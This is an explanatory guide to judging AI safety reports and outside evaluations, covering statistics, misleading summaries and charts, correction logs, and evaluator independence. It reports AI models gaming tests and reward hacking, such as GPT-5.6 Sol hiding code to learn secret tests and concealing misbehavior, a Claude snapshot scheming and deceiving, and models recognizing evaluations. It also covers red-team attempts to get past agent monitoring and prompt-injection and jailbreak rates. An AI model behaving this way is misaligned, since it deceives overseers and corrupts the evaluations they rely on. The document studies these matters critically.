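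Many reports have no error bars at all. *evalci* (2026), a paper presenting free software for these calculations, says researchers have largely published evaluation scores as if they were exact, even though one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. This is a judgment about the field, not a count of system cards. A document may also give error bars for some results but not others. Anthropic put 95% intervals on some charts of Opus 4.6's behavior, which drew on about 2,400 test conversations per model, but gave none for the 45 programming problems, where the uncertainty was much larger. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, asks developers to give the uncertainty and the number of runs for each result.

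### Errors by AI graders

Developers often use another AI model to grade thousands of answers, and the grader's mistakes don't cancel out over that many answers. Suppose Halden's grader catches 80% of dangerous replies and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. If 1% of the old chatbot's 10,000 replies are dangerous, the grader flags 80 of those 100 and 198 of the 9,900 safe ones, for a measured rate of 2.8%. If 2% of the new chatbot's replies are dangerous, the measured rate is 3.6%. The true rate has doubled, but the measured rate has risen by less than a third. Halden could correct both figures if it knew the grader's two error rates, which is why McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report whether they compared an AI grader with people or with other graders.

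Anthropic had Claude look for faults in its tests of Opus 4.6's AI-research ability, and found grading failures and two subtasks in which the model had used forbidden solutions. Anthropic thought such faults made little difference, partly because it ran each test 30 times and usually reported the best score. Reporting the best score protects against a grader that wrongly fails a good run, but it makes the opposite mistake worse, since a single run that the grader wrongly passes can become the reported result. That mistake overstates the model's ability, so it is a cautious error when the tests are used to rule out a capability.

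To estimate how much a grader misses, people have to read some of the replies it passed as well as those it flagged. Halden would need a large sample, because even if its staff read 300 of the old chatbot's 9,722 passed replies and found nothing dangerous, up to about 1% of the 9,722, or 97 replies, could still be dangerous.

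## Compare the summary and the charts with the full results

Most people who rely on a safety report read only its summary and glance at its charts. A developer can run good tests and analyze them properly but still mislead these readers with an overconfident summary or a mislabeled chart. Readers can check for these problems by comparing the summary and charts with the full results, which takes more patience than expertise.

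1. Copy out each sentence of the summary that makes a claim, and find the result behind it.
2. Compare the two for strength, scope and uncertainty.
3. Find the worst results in the body of the report, and look for them in the summary.
4. Recalculate the numbers on the charts from the tables, and check whether a high bar is good or bad.
5. Read the log of corrections, if there is one.

Halden's next report might fail the second step in three ways.

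| Halden's summary | The full result | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "The chatbot refuses harmful requests." | It refused 95% of all requests and 60% of the disguised ones. | Strength: "usually" became "always". |
| "Outside experts found no serious weakness." | Two experts spent a day each on the English version. | Scope: a short test in one language became a finding about the whole product. |
| "Only 1% of replies were harmful." | Graders marked 3 of 300 replies as harmful, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 2.9%. | Uncertainty: the interval disappeared. |

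A summary has to leave things out, so a missing detail isn't a fault by itself. A sentence in the summary is fair if someone who had read the full result would still accept it. Anthropic's "0 of 16" summary of its Opus 4.6 staff survey fails this test because one of the 16 respondents never directly gave a revised answer.

### The 1975 Reactor Safety Study

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study*, also called WASH-1400, which estimated how likely a nuclear power plant was to have a serious accident and how many people such an accident might kill. The study took 60 people three years. The complete report was nearly a foot thick, but its executive summary was 12 pages.

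The study team, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in the summary that a person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident was one in five billion, compared with one in 4,000 in a motor vehicle accident. They also wrote that other kinds of accidents and disasters were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people. The NRC repeated both figures in its press release.

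These comparisons counted only people who would die soon after the accident. Rasmussen's team explained in a footnote that no comparable figures existed for the delayed effects of other accidents. But delayed effects could be most of the harm. For a reactor accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year, figures later in the summary imply fewer than 10 deaths soon after the accident, but 170 extra cancers a year. The team expected that rate to fall over time. Even if it averaged half that over 30 years, about 2,550 more people would get cancer.

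Two numbers in the summary also disagree. The team put the yearly risk of death for someone living near a reactor at one in five billion. For the 15 million people within 25 miles of a reactor site, that comes to 0.003 deaths a year. But a table a few pages later lists 2 expected deaths a year for the same group, more than 600 times as many. The table probably includes later deaths from cancer, but the team did not explain the difference.

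The team reported the uncertainty mostly in the notes under the charts, where it estimated that its accident probabilities could be five times too high or too low. It gave the chance of a core melt as one in 20,000 per reactor per year, without a range. A factor of five either way would put the chance between one in 4,000 and one in 100,000.

In 1977, after a congressman complained about the study and especially its summary, the NRC appointed a review group that included both past critics and defenders. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. But they were certain that the study had understated the uncertainty, because it lacked data and used poor statistics. For cancers, they thought expert opinion ranged up to at least five times the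 study's estimate.

The reviewers also found calculations that ignored how the equipment worked. In a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, the last four working relief valves failed after five and a half hours because their shared air supply ran out. Rasmussen's team treated the timing as random and calculated a 63% chance that the valves would have failed sooner. The reviewers wrote that the same reasoning would give a car that goes 250 miles on one tank of gas a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next.

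Lewis and colleagues called the summary "a poor description of the contents of the report". They thought it was written in a "soothing tone" to reassure the public, and that the NRC should have published any comparison with other risks separately. But they also called the study a conscientious and honest effort, and recommended that the NRC use the study's basic method more widely.

The NRC accepted the criticism. In January 1979 its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement in which the commission withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the summary and called the estimate of overall risk unreliable. The commission told its staff to send the statement and the review to everyone known to have received the study, to attach both to any future copies, and to find out which licensing decisions had relied on the study's numbers.

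Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The body of the study had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as important causes of a possible meltdown, and both contributed to the accident, according to an NRC history. A reader who dismissed the whole study because of its summary would have missed this warning. The September before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not adequately reflect the finding, and that the summary had diverted attention from more serious safety issues.

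### Citations in the "Make America Healthy Again" report

When a report reviews other people's research, the full results are in the studies it cites. In May 2025 a commission led by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on chronic disease in children. It cited 522 studies, and Kennedy called the science "gold standard", according to Fortune (2025).

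Reporters who checked the MAHA report's citations could not find seven of the sources, according to NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist*. The report named the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as first author of a paper on anxiety in adolescents, but she said she had not written it, and the journal issue in the citation contained no such paper.

Seven out of 522 is only 1.3%, but some of the mistakes about real studies were just as serious. The report cited one review as evidence that therapy works at least as well as psychiatric drugs, but the review had not examined therapy. A sleep study cited in a passage about children had tested college students. The commission wrote that children's antipsychotic prescriptions rose by 800% between 1993 and 2009, but the source had found an eightfold rise, or 700%, between 1995 and 2005. These examples don't give an error rate for the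 whole report, because the reporters did not check a random sample of its citations.

NOTUS reported that, within hours of its story, the White House replaced all seven missing sources, five of them with completely different ones. The White House press secretary blamed "formatting issues", according to PBS's *MAHA report with non-existent sources had 'formatting issues,' White House says* (2025), and the health department said the substance of the report was unchanged.

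At least one claim did change. The first version stated that doctors overprescribed drugs in an estimated 25 to 40% of mild asthma cases. The new version dropped the estimate and claimed only that there was "evidence of overprescription". It cited a real study, but the study covered one Medicaid program in Texas, and its author told NOTUS that it could not support a national claim. Where a claim stayed the same and only its source changed, a reader should ask what the claim was originally based on.

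The way officials made the corrections also made them harder to check. Earlier that week, the White House had marked several small corrections in the citations themselves. As reporters found more errors, it stopped marking changes and removed the earlier notes. Outsiders could compare the versions only because the Wayback Machine, an internet archive, had saved copies. Anyone who relies on an online report should save a copy of the version they read.

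AI chatbots are known to invent references, and *The Washington Post* found signs that someone had used one for this report. The health department did not say whether its staff had used one. An invented reference suggests that nobody looked up the source before publication, but it doesn't show that anyone meant to deceive.

### Wrong labels on AI charts

A chart with correct numbers can still mislead if its label is wrong, because readers rely on the label to know whether a high score is good. On page 97 of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a plot labeled "Dishonesty rate" shows Mythos Preview with the highest score, 80.0%. The plot's title and the surrounding section suggest that 80.0% is the model's honesty rate. If so, its dishonesty rate is at most 20%. A plot of hallucinations two pages later seems to have the same error. According to its label, Mythos Preview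 hallucinates most often, but the context suggests the opposite.

In the card's introduction, Anthropic calls Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it has trained "by essentially all available measures", which would be hard to reconcile with the highest rates of both dishonesty and hallucination. This is weak evidence, since the introduction could be the part that is wrong. A reader could settle the question by finding out how Anthropic scored the test, for example whether an honest answer earned a 1 or a 0. Anthropic's changelog of 8 April, the day after publication, lists four corrections, none of them to either plot.

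These labels made Anthropic's model look worse, so probably no one chose them to mislead. But a person or a program that copied the numbers into a comparison of models would rank Mythos Preview last for honesty instead of first. Such mistakes are also easy to catch. When a reader uploaded the card to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked it for problems with the plots, it flagged both.

In OpenAI's charts for the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, some bar heights didn't match their numbers. According to FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025), one chart of test scores had bars of equal height for 69.1% and 30.8%, and a taller bar for 52.8%. The 69.1% was the score of the older model o3, and the 52.8% was the score of GPT-5 without extended reasoning, so the chart made GPT-5 look better than o3 even though it had scored lower. On a chart of how often models deceived users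 in coding tasks, the bar for 50.0% was shorter than the bar for 47.4%.

A viewer could see that the deception chart was wrong, but not whether the mistake was in the label or the bar. If the label was right, GPT-5's deception rate was about 5% higher than o3's 47.4%. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* points out that OpenAI later corrected GPT-5's rate to 16.5%, which fits the original bar. The corrected rate is 65% lower than o3's, which reverses the comparison.

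OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the episode a "mega chart screwup". Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for 'Mega Chart Screwup' from GPT-5 Launch* reported that the charts had made GPT-5 look better at avoiding deception than it was. But judging by the corrected figure, the bar was the right height and the printed 50.0% made GPT-5 look much worse than it was. The chart of test scores did make the model look better than it was.

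### Mythos 5's results on safety research

Every sentence in a summary can be accurate while the bad news appears only in the body. The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, made a complaint of this kind about Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes three ways in which Mythos 5 did worse than earlier models:

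- In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, it was about seven times as likely to compromise safety research tasks.
- The model and its safeguards were less effective at blocking prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.
- It handled conversations involving a risk of self-harm less well.

CAISS called this the clearest sign that Anthropic had made the model look better than the evidence showed, because Anthropic had reported the declines "quietly beneath a reassuring headline".

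CAISS itself says Anthropic published all three results, so Anthropic did not conceal them. Whether the headline was misleading depends on its wording. If Anthropic called Mythos 5 safer overall without mentioning any of the declines near that claim, CAISS has a strong case. If the headline was about ordinary use, and the UK institute had given the model unusual opportunities to interfere with research, the headline and the institute's result could both be accurate. Simula's article doesn't quote the headline, so the article alone doesn't establish that the headline misled anyone.

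The article also leaves out the two rates behind the sevenfold rise. A rise from 0.1% to 0.7% would mean 6 more compromised tasks in every 1,000, while a rise from 10% to 70% would mean 600 more. The strength of the evidence for a rise also depends on the number of tests. If the older model had compromised 1 of 100 tasks and Mythos 5 had compromised 7 of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 0.9 to 56, which includes no change. With 100 times as many tests and the same rates, the interval would clearly exclude no change.

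CAISS's broader claim that such declines are a "frontier-wide pattern" goes further than the evidence in the article. The article's only example of comparable declines outside Anthropic's models is OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISS did credit Anthropic with giving more information than OpenAI or Google about how its models compared with rivals' and about test questions that had leaked into training data.

The complaint is partly right, because Mythos 5 did get worse on several safety measures, and a reader who looked only for an overall verdict could have missed this. Anthropic handled a similar problem well in its earlier card for Mythos Preview, where it called that model its best-aligned and immediately warned that the model's rare misaligned actions "can be very concerning".

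### Reading a correction log

A correction log is a dated list of changes made to a report after publication. A reader can judge whether a change matters by putting the new figure into the summary and checking whether each sentence is still true. A correction affects a conclusion if it reverses a comparison, moves a score across a threshold or removes the only evidence for a claim.

The size of a correction is a poor guide to its importance. Opus 4.6 was so close to the threshold on one virology task that a correction of 0.01 could have moved it to the threshold, while a ten-point correction to a score far below a threshold might change nothing.

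Anthropic's correction to Opus 4.6's BrowseComp score was trivial by this standard. The score fell by about a quarter of a point, which would matter only if a rival's score lay between the old and new figures. The changelog entry also gives enough detail to check the arithmetic. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so the old score corresponds to 1,099 correct answers and the new one to 1,096. The difference of three matches the number of flagged answers that failed Anthropic's rerun.

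Some entries in Anthropic's changelog for Mythos Preview give less detail. In one, Anthropic says it removed a quotation attributed to Mythos Preview because the words came from Opus 4.6. The quotation was in a section of anecdotes about the model's behavior, so removing it probably doesn't affect any safety conclusion. The removal would matter more if Anthropic had used the quotation as evidence of how Mythos Preview reasons about deception. The changelog doesn't reproduce the quotation, so readers need the first version of the card to check whether it did. In another entry, Anthropic notes an update to an outside evaluator's findings but doesn't say what changed.

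Anthropic also had to correct numbers in its card for Claude Opus 4, from a test with "impossible tasks" that a model can pass only by cheating. Corrections to misconduct rates deserve a closer look than corrections to ability scores, because developers often use misconduct rates to claim that a new model behaves better than the last one. The reader should check whether the new model's rate is still lower after the correction, and whether the developer also corrected the older model's rate if the same fault affected it.

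Organizations handle corrections differently. Anthropic puts its changelog at the front of the system card. OpenAI posted corrected GPT-5 charts on its website and apologized on X. The apology may reach people who watched the launch, but someone who opens the page a year later needs a note on the page itself. The White House removed such notes from the MAHA report. The NRC did the most for later readers by attaching the criticism to every new copy of the Reactor Safety Study.

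A report with no corrections may have no errors, or nobody may have looked for any. When there is a correction log, it helps to check whether the corrections raise or lower the model's results. If nearly all of them improve the results, the developer may be rechecking only the numbers it dislikes. Anthropic's BrowseComp correction lowered its model's score, and it came from a better check for cheating that Anthropic didn't have to apply to a card it had already published.

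## Read an outside evaluation with the same care

An outside evaluator can make any of the mistakes that a developer can, and it usually works on terms that the developer helped to set. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and AI companies, along with possible conflicts of interest. Before relying on an outside evaluation, a reader should find out:

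1. who chose the evaluator, and who paid it
2. which snapshot it tested, and with which safeguards
3. how long it had, and whether it could see anything besides the model's answers
4. who could edit the report, remove parts of it or stop its publication
5. whether the evaluator published its own report, or the public has only the developer's account.

If the developer doesn't disclose any of this, the words "independently tested" add little to its own claims.

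### METR's terms with OpenAI and Anthropic

METR tested GPT-5 in partnership with OpenAI before the model's release in August 2025. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. A checklist can cover things testing can't reveal, but the answers come from the company under review.

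OpenAI reviewed METR's report before publication. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what METR had redacted: the exact wording and some details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. He wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. That may well be true, but readers can't judge how much the checklist should have reassured METR without seeing its questions and OpenAI's answers.

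METR was more explicit about its terms when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR (2026) had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential information, and it changed no conclusions at their request. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". A right to block publication matters even if the developer never uses it, because readers see only the reports the developer allowed.

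METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days and tested its ability on five tasks. METR was not paid. It drafted a summary for the system card, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic stated that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of its research, and that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination".

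That sentence is weaker than it sounds. METR asked whether AI was "dramatically" accelerating Anthropic's research, and wrote that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold. If METR would count only a fivefold speedup as dramatic, for example, its findings would not show whether AI had doubled the speed of research.

METR learned more when it had more access. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, it studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. AI's share alone would make progress about 1.8 times as fast as before, or 2.6 times at the top of METR's range, so the estimate doesn't settle whether AI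 had doubled the pace of research.

The choice of data also affected the estimate. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, METR found a speedup of 1.9 times, while Anthropic reported 1.7 in its Haiku 5.5 system card. METR explained that its figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not yet released. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

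METR had the same access when it checked Anthropic's August risk report. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could publish that disagreement even though Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information.

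### Apollo Research and CAISI on Claude

Apollo Research, an evaluator that checks whether models deceive their developers, tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Apollo found that the snapshot schemed and deceived so often that it advised Anthropic not to release the model, even inside the company. Anthropic published this advice in its system card. It attributed the behavior mostly to the snapshot's readiness to follow harmful instructions, and said it had mostly fixed that problem before release.

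A headline that Apollo advised against releasing "Claude Opus 4" would be misleading, because the advice was about an earlier snapshot. Apollo's test also doesn't show that Anthropic's fix worked. The evidence for the fix came from Anthropic's own tests of later snapshots. The best evidence would have come from Apollo rerunning its tests on the released model.

Apollo had only a few days to test Opus 4.6 before its release in early 2026. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing, but the model's outputs often described the situation as a test. Apollo did not believe it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, so it gave no formal assessment. If a developer reported only that Apollo had found no egregious misalignment, the statement would be true but would omit Apollo's main point.

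Suppose an evaluator runs 100 tests on Halden's chatbot and sees no misconduct. If all the tests are informative, the evaluator can rule out misconduct rates above about 3% with 95% confidence. But if the chatbot recognizes 80 of the tests and might behave well only for that reason, the evaluator can count on just the other 20, which rule out only rates above about 14%. The chatbot may have recognized some of those 20 as well, since a model can recognize a test without showing it in its output.

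The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, spent one week testing Opus 4.6 for biological risk. Anthropic's system card describes the test but gives no finding. CAISI may have shared its results privately or considered them too sensitive to publish. The missing finding isn't evidence of a bad result, but without it the test gives the public no reason to think the model is safer. It would have helped if the card had included a sentence saying whether CAISI had reached a conclusion and why the card left it out.

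### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR often summarizes a model's ability as its time horizon. It gives the model software tasks of different lengths, measured by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the length at which the model would succeed half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating.

The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests used to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

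The same results can give different time horizons depending on how the evaluator scores cheating. A model's time horizon here is the task length, measured by how long a person takes, at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If the evaluator counts cheating as failure, the model succeeds 30% of the time, so its time horizon is probably below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, it succeeds 70% of the time and its horizon is probably above 16 hours. If the evaluator discards the four tasks on which it cheated, the model succeeds on three of six, and its horizon is about 16 hours.

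METR calculated the time horizon in all three ways.

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The first confidence interval contains neither 71 nor 270. It accounts for chance but not for the decision about how to treat cheating attempts, which had a larger effect. The second interval is so wide, with an upper end of more than five years of full-time work, because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks.

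METR called none of the three a robust measurement. If it had published only the standard figure, readers would have seen a precise number with a normal-looking interval and no sign that a reasonable alternative was six times as high.

The best figure depends partly on the claim. A company that wants to know how much work it can hand over to the model should prefer 11.3 hours, because it can't use a solution that passes the tests only by cheating. For a claim about danger, counting all cheating as failure could make the model look less capable than it is. Finding a flaw in a testing system can take skill, and a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly.

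METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this mainly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That inference is reasonable, but it is not a result of the time-horizon test. The problem was not limited to this model. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a later METR report, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

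METR also found the model's misconduct somewhat reassuring, because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehavior in fairly obvious ways, and OpenAI noticed and reported incidents. This suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to hide their misbehavior.

That argument is hard to refute, because it can fit both more and less misconduct. Catching clumsy misconduct is good evidence that OpenAI's monitoring can catch it, but weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch a model that hides its actions well. A better test would plant well-hidden misconduct and measure how much of it the monitoring finds. METR acknowledged that a traditional pre-release test could not settle the matter, because settling it requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

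### CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek and American models

Government evaluators don't need a developer's money, but they can have a stake in the result. In September 2025 CAISI published *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, which compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

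CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some of them private. Its main findings were:

- The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where it solved over 20% more tasks.
- One American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance.
- In prompt-injection tests, agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as the American frontier models tested.
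- With a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American reference models complied with 8%.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the software developer Eric Hartford (2025) called the evaluation a political attack. He argued that CAISI had found no back doors, spyware or data theft, and had presented ordinary weaknesses in openly published models as a security threat.

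He is right that being easy to jailbreak does not make a model spyware. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models on its own servers, so its tests could not show what DeepSeek does with the data of people who use its app. But the tests do support a narrower warning. A company that builds an email assistant on R1-0528 should worry if the model readily obeys instructions hidden in a stranger's email, no matter who made the model or how honest they were.

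The choice of comparison models affects what the other findings mean. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, but gpt-oss was the only downloadable model among the four American ones. A reader comparing DeepSeek with other downloadable models therefore needs the gpt-oss results, rather than an average that includes models available only through a company's service. The 94% also matters less to an attacker than it seems to, since an attacker can retrain a downloaded model anyway, and more to a business that relies on the model's refusals to protect its customers.

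The cost finding is useful because it shows that a buyer could get similar performance for less, but it covers one American model and doesn't show that American models are generally cheaper. CAISI's ratios of 12 and four, like the sevenfold rise reported for Mythos 5, are hard to judge without the underlying rates.

In CAISI's defense, it named the models it compared and published a far more detailed account of its methods than the announcement gave. Results from METR, an evaluator with different interests, also lend some support to CAISI's finding about ability. METR evaluated DeepSeek and Qwen models in June 2025 without any company's involvement, and found that DeepSeek's recent models were about as capable at autonomous work as leading models from late 2024. METR's tests didn't measure whether DeepSeek's models are easier to hijack. Lutnick's conclusion that foreign AI is dangerous goes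 well beyond CAISI's evidence, since CAISI had tested only one foreign company's models.

### What happens when the audited company pays

The best evidence on paid auditors comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure its pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, randomly assigned some factories to a system in which they could no longer choose their auditors, a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

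Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied with the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from paying auditors differently and how much from checking their work. An AI evaluation is also less routine than measuring smoke, and an evaluator may have more to lose if the public catches it misreporting. But the experiment shows how inaccurate reports can become when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor and nobody checks the results.

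In financial auditing, for example, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million in 2000 for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the following year, after hiding large debts. In 2002 the United States banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect auditors.

Research on whether such services bias auditors has had mixed results. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that bought more of these services from their auditors. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found that auditors who earned more from these services were no less willing to warn that a client might fail. Enron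 shows that paid auditors can fail badly, but these studies leave it unclear how often an auditor's other business with a client is the cause.

METR avoids much of this problem because it doesn't take payment for its evaluations. It also refuses donations made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it accepts free access to models and depends on developers' cooperation for most of its work. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of them produced in partnership with a developer. The other three were about Chinese models. An evaluator that takes no payment can still lose its access if it annoys a developer.

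### Assurance levels and minimum standards

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors state how much confidence each audit can justify, and they define four AI Assurance Levels. At the first level, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly assess a particular system. At the second, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the company. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

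At the fourth level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues write that neither the third nor the fourth level is feasible yet. Even the best current audit therefore has to trust some of what the company says, and a reader should ask which conclusions depend on that trust.

They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, wait before moving between industry and auditing, and work under standard terms so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. An audit's findings would expire when their assumptions no longer held. Some of the proposal's contributors work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo, that could gain from more auditing. This doesn't make the proposals wrong, and the paper lists everyone's affiliation.

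The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's access, independence and transparency. The standard helps readers notice missing information, because an evaluator that follows it has to address each condition. Developers can still refuse access, though, and an evaluator can meet every condition and still choose a poor test.

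Some remedies address only one weakness. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot by AVERI, an auditing institute that Brundage leads, in which Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts. This keeps Google from training a model on the prompts or adjusting it to pass them, but it doesn't ensure that the prompts are good or that the tested model is the one customers will use.

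### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise. The two companies have carried it out quite differently.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. If Accenture upsets Anthropic, it could lose that joint business as well as its evaluation fee, much as Andersen stood to lose its other work for Enron as well as its audit fee. Nothing suggests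 that Accenture has softened a finding.

METR's arrangement is stronger. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company laptops and access to internal tools broadly similar to that of its own risk-assessment teams. METR can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of a model's design. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that METR may describe what Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees with the removal.

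METR is so far the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluator, and those in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity group SecureBio, need its permission to publish. The phrase "evaluated by independent experts" could therefore describe very different arrangements at the same company. Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the inspectors that regulators station in large banks, but Anthropic takes part voluntarily, while a bank can't send its inspectors away.

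METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research does not test the new terms. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said the work was separate and began well before the embedded program. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that report, and McCandlish defended its heavy redactions but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. If METR has to redact as much under the new, narrower terms, readers will have good reason to doubt that the change made much difference.

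OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz sets out their tasks and some of the limits.

| Assessor | What it will examine | A limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
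| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It has six weeks, and can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but concludes that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and can talk only to certain people. None of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo's terms do include useful protections. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable, and if it refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal.

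Evaluators with limited access can still produce unwelcome findings. In 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and later a METR employee and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. METR reports that both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. Developers also have reason to be cautious about giving access. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached any sensitive information.

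What assessors learn also depends on whether employees feel free to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but Balesni said his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, an assessor interviewing OpenAI's staff could hear less about problems than it would have a few months earlier.

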